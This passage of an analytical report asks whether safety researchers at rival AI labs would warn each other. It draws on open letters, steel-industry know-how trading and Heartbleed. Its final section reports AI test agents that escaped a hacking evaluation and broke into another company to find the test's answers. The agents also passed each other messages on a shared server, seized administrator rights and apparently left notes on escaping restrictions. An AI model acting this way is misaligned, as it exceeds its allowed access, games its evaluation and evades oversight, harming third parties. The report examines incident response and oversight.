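Online forums are even faster. Researchers from many organisations post and comment on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which anyone can read. The students behind the co-authorship map posted it on LessWrong to ask for corrections, and readers promptly sent them lists of missing papers. Readers can check a public claim this way within hours, but nobody can post a confidential claim there without making it public. Private group chats would work better for confidential claims, but outsiders have no good way to find out how many there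 are or who is in them.

### The February letter

Open letters are the best available measure of how many people at rival labs someone can reach. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on the military use of its models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Staff at Google and OpenAI then signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse as well. The letter argued, in part, that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

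Axios counted more than 160 signers from Google on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon put the total at over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later gave almost a thousand. The organisers checked that signers worked where they claimed to. They had no ties to any AI company, but their clear message reached hundreds of people at two rival companies within days.

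From the letter, staff at each company also learned how many people at the other agreed with them, which they could not easily have found out alone. They got this useful information while the decision was still open. But it was about opinions, which employees can share without revealing anything technical.

Relations between the companies' leaders were poor at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's approach to its own Pentagon deal "safety theater". Even so, Fortune reported that employees of OpenAI and Google signed a court filing supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, which suggests that goodwill between staff can survive conflict between their leaders.

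### The July statement

"Pacing the Frontier", a petition to the US government for tools to pace AI development, came out on 28 July 2026. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. A GitHub user's copy of the list from that day has 1,134 signatures (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The table also gives each company's share of the total and Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of its staff who signed, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

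| Employer | Signatures on the first day | Share of all signatures | Share of staff (Trask) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | – |
| Others | 18 | 2% | – |

Trask used slightly later signature counts and took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. The Google figure is the least reliable, because the staff number seems to cover only Google DeepMind, while some signers work elsewhere in Google.

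Most of the signers were not safety researchers. Staff at the three labs supplied 1,054 signatures, and Mentat puts the labs' safety staff at roughly 373, so at least 680 signers must have had other jobs. This is encouraging for an urgent warning because the signers included people who work on training, among them OpenAI's lead for pretraining systems.

The people who write joint papers are, to a large extent, the same people who sign joint letters. At least 16 of the chain-of-thought paper's 41 authors are also on the list, including 14 of the 22 who were at the three labs when the paper came out. Shah, Baker and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic are among them. Adding the two groups together would therefore overestimate how many contacts exist.

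The list gives the names and employers of 867 people, so it also serves as a public directory. It places Baker, Leo Gao and Manas Joglekar, who co-wrote the 2023 weak-to-strong paper, at OpenAI, and their co-authors Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner at Anthropic. That confirms at least six pairs of former teammates split between the two labs, or nine if Pavel Izmailov was still at Anthropic. Some entries were out of date within months, as Jacob Coxon and Jasmine Wang no longer worked for the employers listed for them.

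### How much the letters prove

Signing the July statement was much easier than passing on a warning would be, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Amodei signed it himself, so an Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with their chief executive. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

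Even then, 267 people, or 24%, stayed anonymous. About half of the February signers were anonymous when Engadget counted them. The two letters differed in other ways, but an obvious explanation for the gap is that the February signers were putting pressure on their own employers. Someone who calls a rival about an unreleased model would be acting alone and taking a bigger risk than either group.

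The text was also general enough for people who disagree to sign it. The Decoder quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who did not know what form the new tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than panic. This vagueness helped the petition, but it would make an urgent warning useless.

The statement had more than a thousand signatures on the day it was published, which means that the organisers had been collecting them beforehand. The first-day total is therefore weak evidence of how fast news travels between labs. The February letter is better evidence, because observers could watch the count rise. The statement did get attention, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted a watchdog's view that such agreement among bitter rivals was striking.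 In September, lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the labs to agree on a shared framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). Their appeal came more than five weeks after the statement, which is quick for politics but far too slow for the Friday case.

### Who is left out

Some companies barely appear in these circles. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the one conspicuous absence from the July statement. This might reflect its staff's views, fear of management or a lack of friends at the other labs. Whatever the reason, an Anthropic researcher would probably find it harder to reach someone urgently at xAI than at OpenAI.

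Personal ties also depend on location. Anyone in Berkeley or London can meet lab researchers most weeks, whereas someone in Beijing may have to wait for a conference. Chinese researchers take part in some events. A Tsinghua University researcher spoke at the Seoul workshop, a Fudan University professor helped to plan it, and staff from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the Singapore document. But the two staff letters were about American companies and the US government. A fault in a common training method could affect a Chinese developer just as badly, but few people at the three labs are likely to have a close friend at one.

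Differences in outlook separate researchers who may work in the same building. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted them into safety, which includes subjects such as deception and control, and ethics, which includes bias and fairness. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. Only 16.9% of pairs with one person from each group were connected within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

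They also stress how few people connect the two camps, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between them. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so it mostly reflects the fact that a few authors have a great many co-authors. About half of the authors with two or more papers had done some work on both sides, but the divide could still slow the response to an emergency. An ethics researcher at one lab who noticed a model treating some users strangely might not know anybody on a rival's alignment team, or might know them only as opponents in an argument about priorities.

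### Does a shared outlook help?

People who have read the same papers and trained under the same mentors will understand each other's warnings faster, but they may also believe them too quickly. Suppose a manager at lab B thinks there is a 10% chance that the company's model has a certain fault. A researcher then passes on a warning call, and such a call is five times as likely if the fault is real as if it isn't. The manager should now put the chance at about 36%. A second, independent call of the same quality should raise it to about 74%, but if the second caller only heard the story from the first, it should stay at 36%. Repeated stories like this must be common in a field this small, and the manager may have no way to tell them from independent warnings.

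Similar training can also cause the opposite mistake. The faulty model in the Friday case passes the standard tests. If both researchers rely on those tests, the one at lab B may rerun them, see a clean result and conclude that the friend was wrong.

People in these circles don't all agree. Gao, who signed the July statement, wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Sawyer had serious doubts about slowing down at all. A researcher who wants a warning checked properly could take it to a friend who tends to disagree.

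The risk of believing a warning too easily also depends on what the caller can provide. If the warning comes with a new test that lab B can run on its own model, a shared outlook is mostly an advantage, because it gets someone to run the test that night, and lab B can then rely more on the result than on the friendship. If the warning is only a rumour, several friends who all find it plausible may be relying on the same source.

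## Do people at rival firms warn each other in other industries?

Engineers at competing American steel firms often helped one another with technical problems. In 2014 a friend told a security engineer of a serious flaw in internet encryption about a week before the public learned of it. So a safety researcher could plausibly call a friend at a rival lab. But the steel engineers withheld information that was valuable to their employers, and secrecy about the encryption flaw kept several large companies from hearing of it in time.

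### Know-how trading at steel mills

The best-known study of such favours is von Hippel's *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), the book version of a 1987 article. It covers American minimills, which make steel by melting scrap in electric furnaces rather than from ore. Von Hippel interviewed managers at the four largest firms, six others picked at random, and Quanex, which interviewees had described as unusual. Managers at ten of the eleven said their staff routinely traded proprietary know-how with other firms, sometimes direct rivals. Some had trained a competitor's workers for free or sent people to help a competing plant set up unfamiliar equipment.

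The trading depended on personal contacts. Engineers met at conferences and elsewhere, privately judged who was good at what, and phoned the right person when they had a problem. That person usually helped and expected help in return one day, but refused if the answer seemed vital to their own firm. Nobody kept count of favors or asked for approval, though top managers knew about the trading and set general guidelines.

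Engineers sometimes misjudged what their knowledge was worth. One firm earned an extra $140 a ton on a steel shape only it could roll, until its production staff infuriated the sales department by explaining the technique to a competitor at a trade meeting.

Von Hippel could not check what managers said about their own trading of know-how, but they independently gave detailed and very similar accounts. Quanex chose not to trade because it thought it had nothing to learn from the others. It also saw itself as a maker of specialty steels, and said secrecy was normal in that business. Pilot interviews in other industries suggested that trading was common in aerospace and rare among makers of powdered metals. The steel industry therefore shows that rivals can share a great deal, but it is a poor basis for guessing how much AI labs share.

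### When sharing pays

Von Hippel explained the pattern with a simple model in which two firms each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. A firm earns *R* from a piece of know-how even if its rival has it too, and an extra Δ*R* if the rival doesn't. The table gives one firm's payoff in each case, with invented figures for a small and a large Δ*R*.

| | Payoff | *R* = 10, Δ*R* = 4 | *R* = 10, Δ*R* = 12 |
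|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms share | 2*R* | 20 | 20 |
| Neither shares | *R* + Δ*R* | 14 | 22 |
| Only the rival shares | 2*R* + Δ*R* | 24 | 32 |
| Only this firm shares | *R* | 10 | 10 |

In any single exchange, a firm does best by taking the rival's know-how and giving nothing back. But if *R* is larger than Δ*R*, two firms that expect to deal with each other many times earn more by sharing (20 each, rather than 14). If Δ*R* is larger, they earn more by not sharing (22 each, rather than 20).

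Δ*R* can also change over time. Aerospace engineers said they normally exchanged most know-how freely, but stopped when a competition for an important government contract was near and resumed afterward. Von Hippel's explanation was that a competent engineer could usually work out the same know-how independently, but not before the contract deadline.

This is awkward for urgent warnings, which are useful because lab B has no time to find the fault itself. If both labs are about to release a model, lab A might also gain a lot from lab B's delay, so it could have the strongest commercial reason to stay silent when lab B most needs the warning.

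### What made managers agree or refuse

*Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms* (Schrader 1990), published as a journal article in 1991, tested similar ideas in a survey of technical managers at 127 specialty steel and minimill companies. Schrader wrote to 477 managers and received 294 usable replies. Of those who replied, 83% had given information to someone at another steel firm in the period he studied.

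Half the questionnaires asked about the last request the manager had granted, and the other half about the last refusal. This let Schrader compare 119 real decisions to help with 85 decisions not to. Refusals were fairly unusual. Among managers who were asked about refusals and had received any requests that year, about a third said they had refused none.

The best predictor of whether a manager helped was the manager's belief that helping would make the other person more willing to help later. Managers were also more likely to help people who had a lot of technical knowledge or who could have found the answer elsewhere. They were less likely to help a direct competitor or to share information that was important to their own firm. Still, the other firm was probably a competitor in about 29% of the cases where they helped.

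Steel firms hardly competed on maintenance, simpler ways of working, or meeting safety and environmental rules. Managers seemed more willing to share information about these subjects, but the effect was statistically significant only after Schrader filled in some missing answers with estimates. This is therefore weak evidence that rivals make an exception for safety.

Friendship had no significant effect on the decision to share information, and how much the other firm needed the information had no direct effect. Schrader suggested that friendship might matter earlier, by determining whom people feel able to ask. For the labs, this could mean that a personal tie gets two researchers talking, but their employers' interests then determine what they say.

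However, every decision in the survey began with a request. In the Friday evening example, the researcher at lab B doesn't know there is anything to ask about, so the one at lab A has to volunteer the information. Friendship may well matter more in that situation, because people who hear bad news are more likely to think of a friend than a stranger, but Schrader's data can't show whether it does.

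The steel managers also described a rule that could slow warnings. Someone who received information from another firm was not supposed to pass it on to a third firm, but could say who had it. If researchers followed the same rule, lab B would use a warning from lab A to fix its own model, but would tell lab C only that lab A had information. Lab C would then need a friend at lab A to learn what the warning was.

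### What happens after a colleague leaves

Two other studies used patents to study people who had moved. A patent has to cite the earlier inventions it builds on, so citations are a rough public record of who learned from whom.

Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006), in *Gone but not forgotten*, estimated that after an inventor moves, about 50% more knowledge flows back to the old location than if the inventor had never lived there. They attributed much of this to personal relationships that formed at a shared workplace and lasted after people changed employers. The effect was nearly twice as large between technical fields as within one, perhaps because people in the same field have other ways to hear of each other's work. Safety researchers mostly share a field, so the smaller, within-field effect is probably the better guide for them.

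Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should auld acquaintance be forgot?*, asked whether a company learns from the firm that hires its staff away. They examined about 42,000 patents from 154 semiconductor firms and identified 450 moves by inventors between 1980 and 1994. After controlling for alliances, hiring in the opposite direction and the similarity of the firms' technologies, they found that a firm that lost an inventor to a distant company went on to cite that company's patents about 25% more. There was no significant increase when both firms were in the same metropolitan area or, for foreign firms, the same country.

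Corredoira and Rosenkopf's explanation is that neighbouring firms already have plenty of ways to hear about each other. If this is right, one more move from OpenAI to Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, would add little to what people pick up in shared offices and at workshops, while a move between San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London might create a new way for information to travel. The difference between near and distant firms was clear in their main analysis but much weaker or absent in their other models, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

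The finding about distant firms supports the idea that a lab gains a contact when it loses a researcher, which matters to OpenAI and Google DeepMind because so many of their staff have left for Anthropic. But citations don't show whether former colleagues talk privately. Corredoira and Rosenkopf acknowledge that people may just pay more attention to a company's published work once a former colleague has joined it. They also looked for effects over a period of five years after a move. The two studies are good evidence that connections outlast a job, but weak evidence that people use them to pass on secrets quickly.

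### Would a safety warning qualify?

People in these studies shared information when they expected the favour to be returned, when sharing did their firm little harm, and when the other person could use what they learned. A safety warning best meets the last condition, at least if it comes with a test that the receiving lab can run. Steel engineers also judged advice by trying it.

It is harder to say whether anyone would return the favour. Steel engineers often traded small pieces of information, so one bad trade did little harm. Serious hidden faults are presumably much rarer, so a researcher who gives a warning may wait years for one in return, and by then the friend may have changed jobs. A lab that thinks it is well ahead of its rivals might also reason as Quanex did. But a warning that prevented a disaster would be a very large favour. Among Schrader's managers who had shared information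 that was important to the recipient, about 69% thought it had made help in return considerably more likely, compared with 48% of those who had shared something less important.

The harm to lab A depends on what the researcher says. Describing the bad behaviour and a way to test for it might give away little of commercial value, while the details of the training method could be among the lab's most valuable secrets. The call also reveals that lab A's model has a fault, which the lab might not want its customers to learn from somebody else.

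There is also a commercial argument for calling. Von Hippel gave the hazards of the chemical dioxin as an example of knowledge that rivals can benefit from sharing. If an accident at lab B would lead to public anger or strict new rules for every lab, lab A gains by preventing it. In the model, Δ*R* would be negative. A manager at lab A might accept this argument on reflection, but the researcher has to guess on a Friday night whether the company would agree.

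### Who heard about Heartbleed early?

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that websites use to encrypt traffic. As many as two in three web servers had it, and attackers could use it to steal a site's secret encryption keys without leaving a trace. OpenSSL announced the flaw on 7 April 2014, but some companies had fixed their systems days before.

Cloudflare, which delivers web pages on behalf of other sites, was one of the companies warned early about a security flaw. According to The Verge's *How do you fix two-thirds of the web in secret?*, one of its security engineers got a message from a friend asking for an encryption key as soon as possible. The friend explained the problem only after they had set up a secure channel and a non-disclosure agreement was in place. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed to eWEEK that researchers involved in discovering the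 flaw had notified the company early.

The table is based mainly on a timeline in the Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*. The date for Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, comes from bennyboy64's *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*, which summarizes newspaper reporting.

| Date in 2014 (US time) | Who learned of the flaw | How |
|---|---|---|
| By 21 March | Google | Its own research |
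| By 31 March | Cloudflare | An engineer's friend, probably at Google |
| 1 April | OpenSSL | Google |
| 3 April | Codenomicon | Its own research |
| By 4 April | Akamai, another delivery company | Someone in the "OpenSSL community" |
| Before 7 April | Facebook | It would not say |
| 6 April | Red Hat, which distributes Linux software | Its connections at OpenSSL |
| Early on 7 April | A few other Linux distributors | Red Hat |
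| Later on 7 April | Everybody else | OpenSSL's announcement |

Google told OpenSSL on 1 April that it had already "notified some infrastructure providers under embargo", so Cloudflare apparently heard before OpenSSL's own developers did. People in Silicon Valley security circles said that engineers at Cloudflare and Facebook regularly talked to Google's, and that this was probably how both companies found out. Engineers therefore seem to have used personal ties to pass an urgent and very specific warning from one company to another, as in the Friday example.

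Amazon Web Services, Yahoo, Twitter, Cisco and the makers of Ubuntu Linux were among those who got no warning before the announcement. Some Yahoo services remained vulnerable for up to 48 hours afterward. According to The Verge, even parts of Google were unprepared, because the engineers who knew could not risk telling every team.

The Linux distributors got very little from their early notice. A mailing-list message from Red Hat, *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* (Danen, 2014), quotes another subscriber, who said Red Hat's email had "no detail" and gave a planned release date of 9 April. OpenSSL disclosed the flaw two days before that date.

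OpenSSL disclosed the flaw when it did because Codenomicon's report, sent through Finland's cybersecurity agency, made its team fear that the secret was out. Codenomicon had found the flaw independently and told only the agency, which gave the details only to OpenSSL, as the agency explained on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2014). Because the earlier warnings had been secret, a second discovery was hard to tell from a leak. Jussi Eronen of the Finnish agency thought OpenSSL should have waited so that more sites could fix their systems first.

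### The complaints that followed

Many of the complaints were about Google. Willy Susilo, a computer scientist at the University of Wollongong, called the company "very selfish" for telling "their friends" before OpenSSL. Others objected that Google took at least 11 days to tell OpenSSL. An anonymous person associated with a large Linux distributor said the affair "was bungled horribly" and that distributors should get at least three days' notice, ideally seven.

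Google also had defenders. The security analyst Patrick Gray thought it reasonable for the company to fix its own servers first, and pointed out that the flaw had existed for two years. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher, told The Verge that content delivery companies needed an early start because an attacker could steal their keys unnoticed. Cloudflare, which had benefited from the process, praised it as "responsible disclosure" in *Staying ahead of OpenSSL vulnerabilities*.

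Google's critics had a point about Yahoo, a direct competitor. Schrader's results suggest such a company would be left out, but competition was probably not the only reason. Amazon and Twitter weren't warned either, and each extra person who knew made a leak more likely. Gray said that groups with advance notice "always leak like sieves" and that the best networks relied on trust between individuals. Small trusted networks keep secrets well but miss people who need to know, and an outsider can't easily tell whether someone was left out because of caution or favouritism.

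Engineers at several companies knew about Heartbleed by the weekend before the announcement. Some of them probably had friends at Yahoo or Amazon. If so, too few of them felt free to warn those friends.

### Twenty friends and one order

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for the labs. Suppose 20 people at lab A know about the Friday finding and each has a friend at lab B. Each has a 10% chance of passing the warning on, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so lab B has about an 88% chance of hearing from at least one of them.

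Suppose there is a 70% chance that lab A orders everyone to say nothing and they all obey. Lab B can then hear only in the other 30% of cases, so its overall chance of hearing falls to 26% (0.30 × 0.88). Doubling the number of people to 40 raises that chance only to 30%, and adding more people cannot raise it further.

In general, if *s* is the chance of an order that silences everyone, *p* is each person's chance of speaking without one and *n* is the number of people, the chance that a warning gets through is (1 − *s*)(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ). With 20 people, the second factor is already close to 1, so the first matters most. Cutting the chance of an order from 70% to 50% would raise lab B's chance of hearing the warning to 44% without any new friendships.

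The result depends on the silence being shared, as two variations in the table show.

| | 20 people | 40 people |
|---|---|---|
| No order | 88% | 99% |
| 70% chance of an order that everyone obeys | 26% | 30% |
| 70% chance of an order, which each person has a 1% chance of breaking | 39% | 53% |
| Separate 70% chance of silence for each person | 46% | 70% |

In the last row, each person has the same 3% chance of speaking as in the second row, but their reasons for silence are unrelated. One may be afraid of a manager while another is on holiday. Extra friends don't help when a single decision silences everyone, but they help a lot here because one may be free to talk when the others are not.

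The third row shows that numbers also matter if people occasionally disobey an explicit order. But anyone who does so may lose their job, so a lab that wanted warnings to get through would do better not to depend on disobedience.

Employees can all stay silent without a formal order. They may all have signed the same confidentiality agreement, need legal sign-off from the same office, or have watched the company fire a colleague for talking to outsiders. The aerospace engineers who stopped sharing before a big contract are another example, since they all faced the same deadline. The chance of such a silence at any of the three labs is unknown, and the 70% figure is only an illustration.

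### Differences between these industries and AI labs

Most of what steel engineers traded was not urgent. In one of von Hippel's cases from outside steel, a wood-panel factory had a machine that kept jamming. The operators could stop the machine and clear it until a rival explained how to prevent the jams. Engineers in that position could also take a few days to consider whether their employer would mind, which the researcher at lab A cannot do.

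Warning others was closer to normal work for the Heartbleed engineers than it would be for AI safety researchers, although the engineers did face an emergency. Companies employ security staff to find flaws and tell the people who can fix them, and Google had a published policy for doing so. The policy generally allowed 60 days for repairs before public disclosure, or seven if attackers were already using the flaw. Safety researchers may publish their findings, but calling a competitor about an unreleased model is not normally part of their job.

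Heartbleed was also a flaw in software that neither Google nor Cloudflare had written. Google's engineers could describe it fully without revealing how any Google product worked, and Cloudflare could fix it by installing a new version or switching off one feature. A hidden fault in a model comes from the lab's own training, so a researcher at lab A who described one would reveal more than Google's engineers did. The fix would also take longer, because the lab that receives the warning may have to test its model for days and then retrain part of it.

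Oil exploration companies had a system of scouts that gave them a supervised way to trade information with rivals, more organised than the steel engineers' private favours but less formal than an official exchange. Von Hippel and Schrader (1996) describe it in *"Managed" informal information trading*, and note that many managers are reluctant to allow trading that nobody oversees or documents, because they fear losing out. A lab with the same worry could give a few safety researchers the job of passing warnings to their counterparts at other labs, much as Balesni's job at OpenAI included talking to other companies about monitorability.

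## Who told whom in the AI emergencies of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computer systems. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In both cases, the companies have described official contacts but have not mentioned any warnings between friends. In the July case, OpenAI told the other company on the day it worked out what had happened, a week after the break-in had ended.

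### The notifications in July

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The table is based on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's August technical report.

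| July 2026 | What happened | Who told whom |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents broke into Hugging Face | – |
| By 16 | Hugging Face reported the break-in as the work of an unknown attacker | Hugging Face told law enforcement |
| 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in, still without knowing the source | Hugging Face told everybody |
| 17 | OpenAI asked whether the break-in had affected its data | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer |
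| 19 | A monitoring tool picked up odd activity in OpenAI's research systems | The tool alerted OpenAI's staff |
| 20 | OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials and got in touch about them | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence |
| 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | OpenAI told everybody |

Reuters gave a later date for the first contact. It reported that OpenAI and Hugging Face did not communicate about the break-in until about 20 July, citing Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three people familiar with the investigation (carried in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*). OpenAI dates its question as a customer to 17 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same date but takes it from OpenAI's report. The blogger Willison's *Now we have a timeline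 of the OpenAI accidental attack* lists that contact under 16 July, in notes on a talk by OpenAI staff.

Reuters and OpenAI can both be right if Reuters' sources did not count a customer's routine question, or never heard about it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story had "several inaccuracies" but would not say what they were.

The two companies identified the source almost by accident. On 20 July, while following up the previous day's alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of a break-in, and that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account at the outside service. Neither company could be confident of the link until they talked, because OpenAI knew what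 its agents had taken, while Hugging Face knew what an intruder had stolen.

OpenAI then told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, counts from the start of the break-in to the week in which OpenAI confirmed its role. By OpenAI's dates, Hugging Face waited nine days from the start of the break-in, or seven from its end. Nearly all of that time passed before anyone at OpenAI understood what its agents had done.

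Because of the delay, the police heard about the breach before OpenAI, the company responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on 21 July that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. But The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

### Earlier signs inside OpenAI

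Some of OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble almost two months earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using a shared server to exchange messages with other agents, and that some agents had reached the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the server in the same way. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

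After another alarm on 5 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator rights on the server, and they took it offline. The next day OpenAI reported a flaw in the server's software to its developer, JFrog. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board at that point or see why it mattered that agents were communicating. Three people also told Reuters about notes in which an agent seemed to explain to future versions of itself how to escape OpenAI's restrictions. Reuters could not establish whether those notes were connected to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that,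 in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

At this stage nobody at OpenAI knew enough to warn Hugging Face. The break-in had not happened, and those who had seen part of the problem did not know where it would lead. OpenAI's investigation later found that agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials on 26 May, in work that OpenAI believes was unconnected with the July incident. If someone had noticed this at the time and told Hugging Face, it would have had more than six weeks to look for weak points.

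The OpenAI team that saw the messages in May had information that could have helped warn other labs. An Anthropic researcher who heard that test agents were leaving each other notes on a shared server could have searched Anthropic's own servers the same day. But someone on the OpenAI team would first have had to see this behaviour as a danger to other companies, and a month later OpenAI's own on-call staff did not consider it a reason to stop one test. Staff at the labs probably knew each other well enough to pass on a warning, since organisers must have been collecting signatures for "Pacing the Frontier" from staff at rival labs around the time of the break-in.

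A friendship inside OpenAI might have helped more than one between labs. If someone on the team that saw the messages in May had known someone in charge of incident response and mentioned the messages over lunch, the June alarm might have looked more serious.

OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning. It estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after the event, when it knew what to look for. If the estimate is right, OpenAI could have stopped the test, and nobody would have needed to warn anyone.

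### Where a friend could have helped

A personal tie could have helped most between 13 and 20 July, when Hugging Face had evidence about the intruder and OpenAI had the intruder itself. Someone at Hugging Face could have asked a friend at OpenAI whether they recognised the name of a certain server. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found that name in its records, so this may not have been possible until late in the week. The two companies were in touch on 17 July, and if Hugging Face already had the name by then, neither realised how much they had to discuss.

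A vaguer question would probably have failed. Hugging Face's public notice already described an attack by AI agents that seemed to run on software built for security research. The notice prompted OpenAI's staff to ask about their own data, but even on 19 July, when they were investigating a hacking test that had gone wrong, they didn't connect the test to the attack. A friend would have needed to give them a detail that wasn't in the notice.

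Hugging Face also had good reasons not to ask around. It did not know which model the agents used, and suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one. Neither possibility would have led its staff to suspect an AI company's internal test. Its records of the attack contained credentials, and the company considered it an advantage that none of this material had left its systems. An engineer would have taken a risk by discussing an open police matter with friends at other companies, although asking about one server name would have revealed very little.

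Hugging Face did contact some AI companies, but about their safety filters. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the filters blocked them because the records were full of real attack commands. Tom's Hardware identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it was passing this feedback on to the providers, so Anthropic may well have heard about the attack from Hugging Face before OpenAI admitted responsibility. At that point, however, Hugging Face could not have told Anthropic where the attack came from.

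Even an earlier call would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which was over by 13 July, but it could have helped OpenAI. On 19 July, agents in tests that were still running gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. If a friend at Hugging Face had asked about the server on 14 July, OpenAI might have stopped those tests five days sooner.

### No mention of private calls

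Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI's account of its initial response and the Reuters story do not mention any personal contacts. OpenAI says it worked with Hugging Face, JFrog, the security company CrowdStrike, outside lawyers, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed the models' behaviour.

OpenAI's silence is only weak evidence that there were none. The Reuters story is slightly better evidence, because its reporters spoke to several people with inside knowledge, some of whom revealed things OpenAI had not announced. But those people were describing how long OpenAI took to find out, and may not have known who was talking to whom at Hugging Face.

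OpenAI's speed on 20 July is also a poor basis for predicting how fast it would tell Anthropic or Google DeepMind about a fault in a common training method. Hugging Face supplies a service to OpenAI and is not one of the three labs, and it was the victim of OpenAI's mistake. Once OpenAI's staff were discussing stolen credentials with Hugging Face, they could hardly have kept quiet about where they had found them. In the Friday evening example, lab A has done lab B no harm and can stay silent without lab B noticing.

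### What other labs heard

No published account describes OpenAI warning a rival lab before its announcement on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) said its agents had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, but did not name the software. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that people in the industry were asking for more information. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before the article appeared. A spokesperson promised a technical report "for everyone" once the company finished its review.

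An executive with a well-informed friend at OpenAI would have had less need to ask in public. Some may have asked anyway, because they thought the public should know or because they enjoyed a competitor's discomfort. Their friends at OpenAI may also have known the answers but been unable to share them during the investigation.

OpenAI named the software, JFrog's Artifactory, in an update on 28 July. OpenAI staff gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference, and the full technical report followed on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement. Unless JFrog or a friend told it sooner, a lab running the same software had to wait a week for the name, which is slow for an urgent warning. OpenAI may have had good reason to withhold the name while JFrog worked on a fix, because publishing it would also have helped attackers.

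Meanwhile, OpenAI was contacting the owners of other services that its models had misused. By 28 July it had found that the models had used accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other tests. So OpenAI had a working process for telling victims privately, but in its updates it did not mention one for telling other labs that might be running the same kind of test.

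### Anthropic and Meta look at their own models

Axios reported on 26 August that Anthropic and Meta had said, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had also hacked real-world systems during pre-release tests. Fortune had earlier reported that Anthropic's disclosure came within about a week of OpenAI's.

Axios does not say what prompted either company to look, but pure coincidence is unlikely. If Anthropic and Meta had each made one such disclosure at a random time in a year, the chance of both falling in the 36 days after OpenAI's announcement would be about 1% ((36 ÷ 365)² ≈ 0.01).

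OpenAI's announcement is the simplest explanation for the timing. It gave every lab that tests its models' hacking skills a reason to search old records, since OpenAI's own review had found cases that nobody had noticed. The announcement also gave labs a reason to disclose what they found quickly, because admitting a problem soon after a rival would attract less criticism than waiting for a journalist to discover it.

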